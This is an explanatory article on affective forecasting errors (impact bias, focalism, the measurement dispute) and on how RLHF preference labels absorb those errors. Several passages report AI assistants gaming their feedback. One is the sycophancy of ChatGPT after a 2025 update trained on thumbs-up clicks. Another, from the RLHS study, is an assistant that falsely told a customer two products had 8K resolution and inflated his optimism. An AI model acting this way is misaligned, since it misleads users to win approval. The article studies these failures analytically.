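# Affective forecasting errors and reward models trained on human feedback

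## What is an affective forecast, and where does AI training rely on one?

An affective forecast is a prediction of how a future event will make someone feel. People rely on such predictions, often without noticing, when they choose a career, decide whether to marry, or pick a car. Psychologists have compared these predictions with the feelings that follow. Their best-known finding is that people tend to expect stronger and longer-lasting reactions than they have.

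The finding is relevant to AI because developers train many AI assistants on people's judgements of which answer is better. Someone who judges advice before anyone has acted on it has to guess how things will turn out, and may also guess how the outcome will feel, so the training data includes these guesses.

### The four parts of a forecast

In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide a forecast of a feeling into four parts: whether it will be good or bad (its valence), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last.

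People seldom mispredict valence, meaning whether a feeling will be good or bad. Wilson, Gilbert and three colleagues staged a dating game in which college students competed for a hypothetical date. Every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the actual winners were, on average, in a better mood than the losers. People are also fairly good at predicting which emotion they will feel. When Robinson and Clore gave people written descriptions of pictures, the readers correctly expected a snarling wolf to frighten them more than a kissing couple would, and a filthy toilet to disgust them more than the wolf.

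Feelings are harder to predict in complicated social situations. Woodzicka and LaFrance described a job interview to a group of women and asked how they would react to three sexually harassing questions. The women expected to feel mostly anger, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question. Women who faced the same questions in an actual interview felt mostly fear, and all of them answered every question.

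Most errors in affective forecasting concern how strong a future emotional reaction will be or how long it will last. Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate either one. Wilson and Gilbert's shorter 2005 article, also titled *Affective Forecasting*, gives the example of a buyer who overestimates the pleasure a new car will bring and might do better to spend the money on something else.

Suppose the buyer usually rates her happiness at 5 out of 10 and expects the car to raise it to 9 for a year. In the first week she reports a 7. That two-point gap is intensity bias, an error about how strong a feeling will be at a given time. By the third month she is back at 5, about nine months earlier than she predicted. This is durability bias, an error about how long a feeling will last. A researcher who phones her only in the sixth month sees only that she forecast a 9 and reported a 5, and cannot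 tell how much of the gap comes from an exaggerated peak and how much from a faster decline. Wilson and Gilbert originally called the whole phenomenon durability bias and dropped the name for roughly this reason.

People can also underestimate their future feelings. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Wilson and Gilbert consider underestimation less common than overestimation, though psychologists dispute how much of the measured overestimation comes from how researchers phrase their questions.

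### How human judgements train a model

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. In a game, the score can be calculated from the rules. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to someone wondering whether to buy a car, so developers estimate the score from people's judgements. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two 2011 papers on inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviours.

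OpenAI set the pattern for language models with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers started with a model that could continue text and trained it on example answers so that it would respond to instructions. They then had about 40 contractors rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

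The next step turns the pairs into a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

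$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the car buyer receives two answers. Answer A warmly encourages her to buy, and answer B suggests keeping the old car for another two years. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

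The training data record which answer a judge chose from each pair, but not why. Training computes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ for each pair and adjusts the reward model to reduce it, which makes the judges' choices more probable under the model. If the judge chose A and the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

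The last step trains the policy, which is the AI system that will talk to users. It answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to pursue the score.

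In the InstructGPT setup, each training episode consists of one prompt and one response, so it ends before the buyer would visit the dealer. What would happen to her afterwards can affect the reward only to the extent that a judge anticipated it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make the related point that the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them, and that a policy can exploit the difference.

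Some training now avoids affective forecasts by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Other methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, so any forecasts behind those preferences remain in the training data. Lambert reports that AI-generated judgements have replaced some human ones, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

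### Where the forecast enters

Many judgements involve no forecast. A rater who marks an answer down for ignoring half the question is assessing the text itself. The judge needs to make a forecast if the quality of an answer depends on what happens after someone reads it. What they have to predict depends on who they are and when they are judging.

Hired raters often have to make predictions on behalf of strangers. The InstructGPT contractors had not written most of the prompts, and the researchers acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the user wanted. For the final evaluations, OpenAI gave contractors two questions to settle difficult cases. The first was which output was more likely to harm an end user, which requires a prediction about events. The second was which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them, which invites raters to imagine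 their own reaction and attribute it to the user. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had also asked contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Even without such questions, raters work under time pressure and may, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, reward confident but wrong answers.

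An immediate rating is a judgement that a user gives at the end of an interaction, before its consequences are known. The user knows her own wishes better than a contractor does, but like the contractor, she has not yet acted on the advice. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. The company thought this change, combined with others, may have pushed the model towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up is hard to interpret, however, because the buyer who clicks it may mean that the advice will work out, that she will love the car, or that she enjoyed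 the chat.

Some developers replace the person with a language model that plays a user and reports that user's reactions. In *RLVER* (2025), this simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100, which it updates after every reply. The reward is the score at the end of the conversation divided by 100. *EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust instead, and instructs the simulator not to accept apologies too quickly and to make large changes only when a reply shifts the user's position.

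The number is best understood as a language model's prediction of how a person with that profile would feel at that point. As far as anyone knows, no one feels anything in these conversations, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cautions that a model's emotion ratings are not evidence that it feels. Like other AI judges, the model provides a proxy for human preference, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that any bias in such a proxy can distort what the policy learns. Unless the designers extend the story, the prediction stops at the last reply, well before the car arrives.

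The remaining kind of label is the hindsight rating, which a person gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed training on such ratings in *RLHS*. They define the "foresight value" of an interaction as the benefit a person expects given what she believes when the conversation ends. The assistant helped to form those beliefs, so it can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic. The "hindsight value" is the average benefit over outcomes drawn from a separate model of the world, which the assistant's answer need not influence. A person giving a hindsight rating no longer has to guess the outcome, but she may still have to predict how long she will care about it.

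### Three ways for a label to mislead

Suppose the buyer prefers answer A, the encouraging one, buys the car, and is no happier six months later than she would have been with her old one. The dataset records that A beat B, but at least three different histories could have produced that record.

She may have been wrong about what would happen, an error called outcome misprediction. According to Answer A, the car would fit in her garage, but it does not. *RLHS* contains a pure case of this error, in which a trained assistant told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution he wanted when neither did. The customer could have been right about how much he would enjoy an 8K screen, but he did not get one.

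Or the car may be exactly what answer A described. It fits in the garage, costs as much to run as she expected, and never breaks down. But she expected it to delight her for a year, and by the third month it is just the thing she drives to work. This is an affective forecasting error, and more information about the car would not have prevented it.

In the last history, she predicted nothing. Answer A was friendly and took her side, and she clicked thumbs-up because it made her feel encouraged. The click correctly reported how she felt. The feeling had gone by the evening, but she never said it would last. If anyone is mistaken, it is whoever reads the click as a measure of lasting benefit. If she had only wanted some cheering up, the same click would have been a good label.

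Wilson and Gilbert use "affective forecasting error" more broadly, to include mistaken forecasts that come from imagining the wrong event. They call this the misconstrual problem, and their main example is the women who predicted anger at the interview. But they also observe that misconstrual can push a forecast in either direction. For example, an expectant mother may picture an easy birth and have a hard one, or the reverse. Misconstrual therefore cannot explain why people overestimate so much more often than they underestimate. In their 2005 account, the impact bias appears even when people know what the event is likely to involve, which is a good reason to keep outcome misprediction separate.

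The distinction also matters in practice because each problem takes different measurements to detect. To detect outcome misprediction, a researcher compares what the buyer expected to happen with what did happen. To detect an affective forecasting error, the researcher needs a purchase that went as expected, along with the buyer's forecast and her later feeling on the same scale. To detect a passing feeling, the researcher has to ask how she feels when she gives the rating and again later. If researchers have only a high rating from Monday and a low one from June, they can't tell which of the three problems occurred.

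The histories can also overlap. Answer A might exaggerate both the boot space and the joy of ownership to a buyer already in a good mood. Which errors she can catch in a later rating depends on when she gives it. If she rates the advice on the day the car is delivered, she will know whether the car fits in the garage but will still be forecasting how she will feel about it in the spring.

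## How large are the errors, and are they partly an artefact of measurement?

Psychologists measure an affective forecasting error by asking people how happy they will be after an event, asking how happy they are once it has happened, and taking the difference. The difference is large in the best-known studies, but since 2012 psychologists have disagreed about whether people in those studies were really asked the same question both times.

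### The founding studies

Much of the early evidence comes from *Immune neglect* (1998), in which Gilbert, Pinel and three colleagues reported six studies of bad events, including an election defeat and rejection by an employer. In all six, people overestimated how long their reactions would last.

For one of the studies, the researchers wanted an event that nobody could secretly welcome, so they chose being denied tenure, the permanent post that assistant professors work towards. They used records from the College of Liberal Arts at the University of Texas at Austin to identify people who had come up for tenure between 1984 and 1994, and asked them how happy they were in general. Current assistant professors in the same departments estimated how happy they would be at various points after getting tenure or being denied it. They expected a denial to hurt for longer than it had hurt the people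 who had been denied.

Psychologists usually express such a gap as an effect size:

$$g = \frac{\text{average forecast} - \text{average reported feeling}}{\text{standard deviation of the answers}}$$

The effect size $g$ is the gap between predicted and actual feelings, measured in standard deviations. Its sign is reversed for bad events, so a positive $g$ always means overestimation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) puts the tenure study at 0.69, which would be a gap of about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale if the answers had a standard deviation of 1.3.

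They estimate the error at about 1.0 in each of two studies of a student housing lottery, which Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert published in 2003. The students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories, but the dormitory affected their happiness much less than they had expected. This is good evidence because the lottery decided where students lived, so those in the popular buildings had no reason to be happier from the start.

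The break-up study in *Immune neglect* gives an example of a gap of this size in raw scores. On a seven-point scale, 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would average 3.89 two months after one. The 36 students who had broken up within the past two months reported an average of 5.42, about as happy as the 194 were at the time. Students in the same study were accurate about new relationships. Single students predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into one, and students who had been in one for up to six months reported 5.91.

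The forecasts and the reports came from different people, though. Some of the 36 had presumably ended the relationship themselves, so they had not experienced the event that the others imagined. The tenure study avoids this second problem, but it also compares one group's forecasts with another group's feelings.

### Two questions with the same wording

The car buyer forecast a 9 but reported a 5 when a researcher phoned in the sixth month. Suppose the researcher had first said, "Imagine you have bought the car. In general, how happy will you be?" and then asked on the phone, "In general, how happy are you these days?" The wording matches, but the buyer answered the first question with the car in mind and may have thought it was about the car. When the phone rang, she was worrying about a deadline, and nobody mentioned the car. If the researcher had asked how she felt about the car, she might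 have said 8.

Levine and colleagues argued that most affective forecasting studies have this flaw. People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their general mood, and both can be real. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, the diaries looked much as they had before, but the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked them about the attacks.

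To test the idea, Levine and colleagues recruited 439 students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and analysed the 394 who preferred one of the two main candidates. Each student imagined that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel "in general", and half predicted how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after he won, the researchers again split each group at random, asking half how happy they felt in general and half how happy they felt about his election. All answers were on a scale from 1 to 9.

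The wording of the forecast made almost no difference. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 when asked the general question and 7.50 when asked the specific one, and supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted 3.01 and 3.06. But the wording of the later question mattered a lot. Among students asked how happy they were in general, Obama's supporters had overestimated their reaction by 0.48 standard deviations and McCain's supporters had overestimated theirs by 1.44. Among students asked how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters had been right on average, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

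The correlation between forecast and feeling was 0.89 with the specific question and 0.30 with the general one. The 0.89 somewhat overstates the forecasters' accuracy because it pools Obama's and McCain's supporters, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's supporters would be.

The researchers also checked how people understood the question. They asked another 200 students to imagine their candidate winning in 2012, and then to say what they had taken the question to mean. Of those who got the general wording, 75% said they had predicted how they would feel when the election came to mind, rather than for most of the day. These students predicted 7.74, against 7.04 for those who had read the question as the researchers intended. The check is imperfect because the mistaken reading shared more words with the scenario, which may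 have led some students to choose it.

If people misread the question, a clearer one should reduce the error. The researchers tested this with 181 psychology students awaiting an exam. Half answered only the usual question about happiness "in general". The other half first predicted how they would feel about the grade and said whether it would affect their overall mood, so they were unlikely to think the general question was about the grade.

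Most of the students (140) got a lower grade than they expected. With the usual wording, they predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. With the two extra questions, they predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63, so the clarification removed about two thirds of the error. When the question was about the grade itself, the average forecast was 4.34 and the average feeling was 4.04, a difference well within chance.

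The results for good news are much weaker. Levine and colleagues found no significant overestimation among students who got the clearer question and then did as well as they had expected or better. But only nine of those students did better than expected, too few to show that the error had gone away. Those nine had predicted 6.78 and reported 5.44, a larger gap than the one that remained among the disappointed students.

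Averages can also hide individual mistakes. Even for feelings about the grade itself, where the students were right on average, many individual forecasts were wrong, and forecasts correlated with later reports at only 0.31. One reason the researchers suggest is that "lower than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a fail, so some students' errors may have been outcome mispredictions.

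### The meta-analysis and the reply

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. Overall, people overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. They sorted the studies by whether the later question about people's feelings mentioned the event and whether it came immediately after the event, counting any pause, even a few minutes, as a delay.

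| Later question | Timing | Effect size ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Only the error in the first row differs reliably from zero. But the estimate in the third row, for feelings about an event after some time has passed, is based on just seven studies. Its interval includes both zero and an error almost as large as the one in the first row.

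Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the 2012 team had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and pooled conditions that researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. For example, some experiments include a treatment meant to reduce the error, and averaging the treated and untreated groups makes the error look smaller than it normally is.

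In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues answered the complaints and reported how the changes affected the results. Without the error-reducing treatments, the figure for feelings about an event after a delay rises from 0.37 to 0.53 and becomes statistically significant. With Wilson and Gilbert's recoding, the figure for feelings about an event immediately afterwards rises from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 if the most disputed studies are left out.

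One of the disputed studies concerned a spring-break holiday, which can produce both joy and irritation. Wilson and Gilbert treated the holiday as a good event for forecasts of positive emotion and as a bad one for forecasts of negative emotion. By this rule, a student who expected too much joy and too much irritation overestimated twice. If the holiday counts only as a good event, the two errors offset each other and the effect is zero, as in the 2012 table. Levine and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert had applied their rule to this study alone, though many other events also produce mixed feelings.

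The 2012 coding also has oddities. Its table gives −0.10 for the study of break-ups and new relationships. The accurate forecasts about new relationships alone produce that figure, while the published averages for break-ups would give about 1.0. The journal later published a correction to *Accuracy and artifact*, so the individual entries deserve some caution.

The main pattern remained after recoding with Wilson and Gilbert's choices. The error was still larger for general feelings after a delay than for feelings about an event immediately after it. Researchers still dispute whether the smaller error is close to zero or about half a standard deviation, and the meta-analysis has too few studies in those rows to settle it.

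The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it made no sense to count a two-minute pause as a delay, since people would still be thinking about the event. To test this, Levine and colleagues gave 94 people a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and asked how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. The average forecast was 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the article and rated how they felt. The average rating was 4.33 among those who rated their feelings at once, 3.41 among those who first answered questions about how well written the article was, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video.

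The researchers concluded that a short distraction can create most of the apparent error. The forecasters did not know about the video, so they could hardly have allowed for it. But the result also offers some support for Wilson and Gilbert. About a third of the distress had gone within two minutes, and their concept of impact bias includes failing to foresee how quickly feelings fade. Forecasts were also 0.6 points too high even for people who answered immediately, although that gap could have arisen by chance.

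Wilson and Gilbert suspected that the misreading was itself a case of focalism, the tendency to think too much about one event and too little about everything else. Levine and colleagues found little sign of this. Students who got the clearer exam question expected to think about their grade as much as the others did. In the election survey, people who cared more about the result were no more likely to misread the question.

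### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. Some of that error remained in the exam study even after the researchers clarified the question. Both also accept that people can be wrong about how long a feeling will last. Levine and colleagues said they had tested the strength of feelings at a given time, not how those feelings changed over time. But they warned that studies of duration often ask the same general question on several dates, so misreading could inflate those results too.

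They disagree more about what matters in practice. Levine and colleagues argue that people often choose by how strong a feeling will be at its peak, and that this is quite sensible. Parents who have lost a child may feel extreme distress only when they think about the death, but knowing that their general mood has recovered would not persuade them to let their other children play in traffic. A holiday or a visit to the dentist also matters mostly while it is happening. The argument is weaker for purchases such as a car, which people often justify by how much better everyday life will be.

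### Strength, frequency and mood

If the usual question mixes several things together, researchers can ask about each one separately. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) did this in two field studies, reported in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*. They asked how strongly people would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and how it would affect their overall mood. They also asked the usual general question for comparison.

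The first study followed 643 students, who made forecasts before an exam and reported their feelings two days after getting the grade. The second followed 706 people through the 2016 US presidential election. They reported their feelings in the week of the result and again three weeks later. The table shows the average forecast minus the average feeling, so a positive number means people overestimated their feelings.

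| What people predicted | Exam grade | 2016 election |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general (usual question) | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| Strength of feeling about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Frequency of that feeling | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Overall mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |

People were close to right about strength, although the exam students overestimated it by a small but statistically reliable amount. Both groups were further off about frequency. The exam students did only slightly worse on mood than on strength, while people in the election study did much worse. The election study's three figures are not exactly comparable, because the answer scales for frequency and mood had eleven steps and the scale for strength had nine.

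The election study also tracked the errors over time. Each step on the mood scale stood for 10% of the day. In the week of the result, people had overestimated the time they would spend in the predicted mood by about 8% of the day. Three weeks later, the overestimate was about 18%. The error about strength stayed near zero, and the error about frequency hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that people expect an event to affect their mood for longer than it does, and the question behind it is hard to misread.

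Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, found the same ordering for a happier event. They followed 178 medical students through Match Day, when graduates in the United States learn which hospital programme will train them for the next three to seven years. The students predicted that their happiness about the match would have a strength of 7.64 on a nine-point scale, and reported 7.53 a few days later. They expected to spend 69% of the day in a happy mood and reported 62%. They also overestimated how often they would feel happy about the match, but only slightly.

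The average forecast was again close because high and low guesses nearly cancelled out, but the typical student misjudged the strength of the feeling by 0.89 points. Carlson and colleagues also asked people how they had made decisions about medical training, university applications and voting, and how they would decide whether to travel during the Covid-19 pandemic. In each case, people said they relied more on the expected strength of a feeling than on its frequency or duration. Carlson and colleagues take this as good news, since people seem to rely on the forecasts they make best. But "duration" here meant the share of a single day spent in a happy mood, which is a poor guide to how a student will feel in the third year of a residency.

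Fewer studies have tested forecasts over several years. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) used a survey that followed the same people over time to compare home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. Buyers became more satisfied after moving in, but they had expected a larger long-term gain. Both answers concerned overall life satisfaction, so a mismatch between the questions is a less likely explanation for the gap. Outcome misprediction is harder to exclude, because the house and the buyer's circumstances can change unexpectedly in five years.

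People seem to forecast their feelings about life-changing events roughly as accurately as their feelings about ordinary ones, even though they have never experienced the life-changing events before. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, re-sorted the studies from the 2012 meta-analysis and found an average error of 0.71 for life-changing events and 0.70 for ordinary ones. However, only four studies covered life-changing events, and any distortion from the usual general question would affect both averages.

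### When people are right, and when they underestimate

Forecasts can still be wrong when people are asked about the event itself. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) asked people to name a good or bad event that was almost certain to happen to them in four weeks, such as a grandson's first birthday or having to give relatives bad medical news. They telephoned within eight hours of the event and asked how people felt about it, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). The 295 participants had predicted an average of 6.99 and reported an average of 7.49.

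People felt better than they had expected, underestimating the pleasure of good events such as birthdays and overestimating the distress of bad news. The error was larger for bad events. Because the events were nearly certain and did take place, large mistakes about what would happen probably explain less of the error here than in most studies. The average error was only half a point, but it occurred even though the question was specific and people reported their feelings the same day.

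Recent studies also suggest that people overestimate negative feelings more consistently than positive ones. In *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, Patel and Urry (2024) reviewed a selection of recent work on how well people predict the strength of their emotions. In their table, 16 of the 21 entries for negative feelings record overestimation, while the 17 entries for positive feelings include six overestimates and six underestimates. In one study, people about to run a race overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would be and underestimated their pride and confidence.

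This count is only a rough guide because it ignores the size and quality of the studies and comes from a selective review. Most of the studies measured excited or agitated states, such as enthusiasm and anger, and very few looked at calm or contentment. Patel and Urry called for a new meta-analysis to test whether the errors depend on the emotion and on how researchers measure it.

People are most likely to underestimate their future feelings when something important is missing at the time of the forecast. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of heroin users who, just after injecting, underestimate how much they will crave the drug later. Lench and colleagues cite cases in which people underestimated their reaction to an experience that included the smell of baking cookies, and others in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger. Levine and colleagues cite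 research finding that widows and widowers underestimate how strongly they will grieve around the anniversary of the death.

### Which errors are well supported

The best-supported error is that people overestimate how often they will have feelings about an event and how far it will shift their overall mood. Researchers have found this at delays of a few days to three weeks, using questions that separate mood from feelings about the event. In the election study, the error about mood grew with time. The evidence for delays of several years is thinner and leaves more room for outcome misprediction.

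People are much better at forecasting how strongly they will feel about an event when they think of it. The average error is often small, even days or weeks later. It is probably not zero, especially for bad events, and Wilson and Gilbert would put it at about half a standard deviation. Some people overestimate their feelings and others underestimate them, so a small average error does not mean that any one person's forecast is reliable.

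The large effects in the founding studies are harder to interpret because they come from general questions asked after a delay. In the one experiment that clarified such a question, about two thirds of the error disappeared among students with disappointing grades. That fraction may not apply to tenure or housing, but the result is a good reason not to treat an effect of 0.7 or 1.0 as the true size of people's forecasting errors.

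The car buyer may therefore be nearly right about how pleased she will be whenever she thinks about the car. She is more likely to be wrong about how often she will think about it and how much happier her ordinary days will be.

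## Why do people overestimate their future feelings?

The car buyer is thinking about the car when she makes her forecast, but by the sixth month her mind is on other things, such as a deadline at work. This error, called focalism, is a well-tested explanation for why people expect events to affect their daily lives more than they do. People also fail to foresee how they will come to terms with bad news, base their forecasts on unusual memories, and assume that they will keep wanting what they want now.

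All of these can make a forecast too extreme, but they affect choices differently. If the buyer overestimates the pleasure of two cars by the same amount, she still picks the one she will enjoy more. If she overestimates only one, she may pick the wrong car, and anyone who treats her choice as evidence of what is good for her will be misled too.

### Focalism and the listing exercise

*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested the first explanation on college football fans. If people exaggerate because they picture only the game, picturing the rest of the week should make their forecasts milder.

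About two months before a game in 1996, 27 fans at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be in general after a win and after a loss. Before predicting, about half of them completed what the researchers presented as a separate "diary study". They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and studying, on the Monday after the game, then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour of that day.

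Fans who had not done the exercise expected a win to make them 1.43 points happier on a nine-point scale, but the day after Virginia won, they were 0.14 points less happy than when they made the forecast. Fans who had done the exercise expected a rise of 0.08 points and reported a fall of 0.54. The average error was therefore 1.57 points without the exercise and 0.62 with it, about 60% smaller.

With so few people, the remaining 0.62 could be chance, but the difference between the two errors was not quite statistically significant either. The fans who did the exercise also started happier (7.46 against 6.71), so they had less room to predict a rise.

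Larger studies give firmer evidence that the exercise makes forecasts milder. Among 88 fans of Virginia and Virginia Tech, it moderated predictions for the three days after a game, but not for the day of the game. The researchers did not measure how those fans felt afterwards, but two years later they followed 263 fans through part of a season and found that Saturday's result made no reliable difference to happiness on the following Monday or Tuesday. Some of these fans listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of their 283 answers mentioned the game. Compared with the happiness the later group reported, even the milder forecasts in the earlier study were too extreme.

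The exercise seems to work by changing how much people expect to think about the event. Fans who did it expected to think about the game less, and when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, the exercise's effect on predicted happiness shrank. The pattern was clear when they combined four studies, but only one of the four showed it convincingly on its own. The analysis also cannot establish which change came first. Some fans may have lowered their happiness forecast and then adjusted their estimate of how much they would think about the game to match.

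The exercise might instead have worked by reminding people of other pleasures and annoyances, which would cancel out their feelings about the main event. To check, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine a space accident that killed several astronauts. One group first rated how much time they would spend on pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and another rated only neutral ones, such as cooking. Both exercises made the forecasts milder by a similar amount, so remembering that one will be busy appears to be enough to moderate forecasts.

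Sevdalis and Harvey raised a different doubt when they found, in a later experiment, that solving anagrams also made people's judgements of their feelings milder. They suggested that any demanding task might do this by occupying working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else. In *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* (2010), Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues tested this idea during the 2004 US presidential election. They measured the working memory of 57 students and gave half of them three minutes to list their activities on a typical weekday.

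Making a list had a large effect on the 37 supporters of John Kerry, who lost. Those who had not made one expected to be 2.61 points less happy two weeks after a defeat, and were 0.94 points less happy. Those who had made one expected a fall of 0.89 and reported a fall of 0.63. Supporters of George W. Bush had made fairly accurate forecasts, so the exercise had little to correct. Working memory was unrelated to how extreme the forecasts were, which counts against the idea that the exercise works by occupying it.

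Focalism should make people overestimate their reactions to both good and bad events, and more so for the days afterwards than for the event itself. The error may also be larger for outcomes that people care about. Kerry supporters who thought the election was more important predicted a much lower mood (a correlation of −0.59), but their actual mood was only weakly related to importance (−0.16, which could be chance). Wilson and colleagues also expected focalism to be stronger for more distant events, because people can picture next week's appointments but imagine next year as nearly empty. They had not tested this, and they warned that the exercise might do little to correct forecasts about winning the lottery or becoming paralysed.

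Most of these studies asked about happiness in general, and the measurement dispute centres on that wording. But in a small follow-up, Wilson and colleagues asked 15 fans how often they would be in a good mood after a win. The average forecast was 7.80 and the average report was 6.47, so the error did not depend on that wording.

### What stands out in a comparison

A football fan who overestimates both the joy of winning and the misery of losing is still right to want a win, though it matters less than he thinks. Choosing between two places to live is more complicated, because each has many features and some are easier to picture than others.

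Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, from −5 to +5. Others rated the life of a student with the same values and interests at another university. Both groups also rated 11 aspects of life, from job prospects to winter weather.

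After adjustment for demographic differences, Californians rated their own lives only 0.01 points higher than Midwesterners did. But Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour, and Californians predicted 0.64.

The students were right that Californians liked their weather better. Midwesterners predicted that Californians would be 4.42 points more satisfied with their winters, and the actual gap was 4.03. But the students gave the weather too much weight. They rated climate as more important to the well-being of someone in the other region than to someone in their own. They also expected Californians to be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities, although satisfaction with these hardly differed between the two regions. When the researchers adjusted for expected satisfaction with either the climate or cultural opportunities, the predicted gap in overall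 satisfaction was no longer statistically significant.

The focusing illusion, as Schkade and Kahneman call it, is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever part of a life has one's attention. They found signs of it in a survey of 119 students about people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia thought such people spent 43% of their time in a bad mood and 32% in a good one. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% and 53%.

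The California study has two limitations. Nobody in it moved, so it does not show how moving would have changed any one student's life. People rating their lives as a whole may also overlook real benefits. Schkade and Kahneman accept that sunshine probably makes some moments more pleasant, even if Californians seldom think of it when asked about life satisfaction.

When people compare options, the focusing illusion exaggerates the differences that are easy to see. If two cities differed only in weather, a student would overestimate how much happier he would be in the sunnier one but still choose correctly. He could choose wrongly if the sunnier city were also far from his friends and he had not pictured an ordinary Tuesday without them. Similarly, the car buyer can easily picture the car but has not yet thought of the dozens of small things she would otherwise spend the money on.

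### Immune neglect

Focalism cannot fully explain why people overestimate their future feelings, because it should apply about equally to good and bad events. In the first three studies in *Immune neglect*, people overestimated the length of their reactions to bad events much more than to good ones. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

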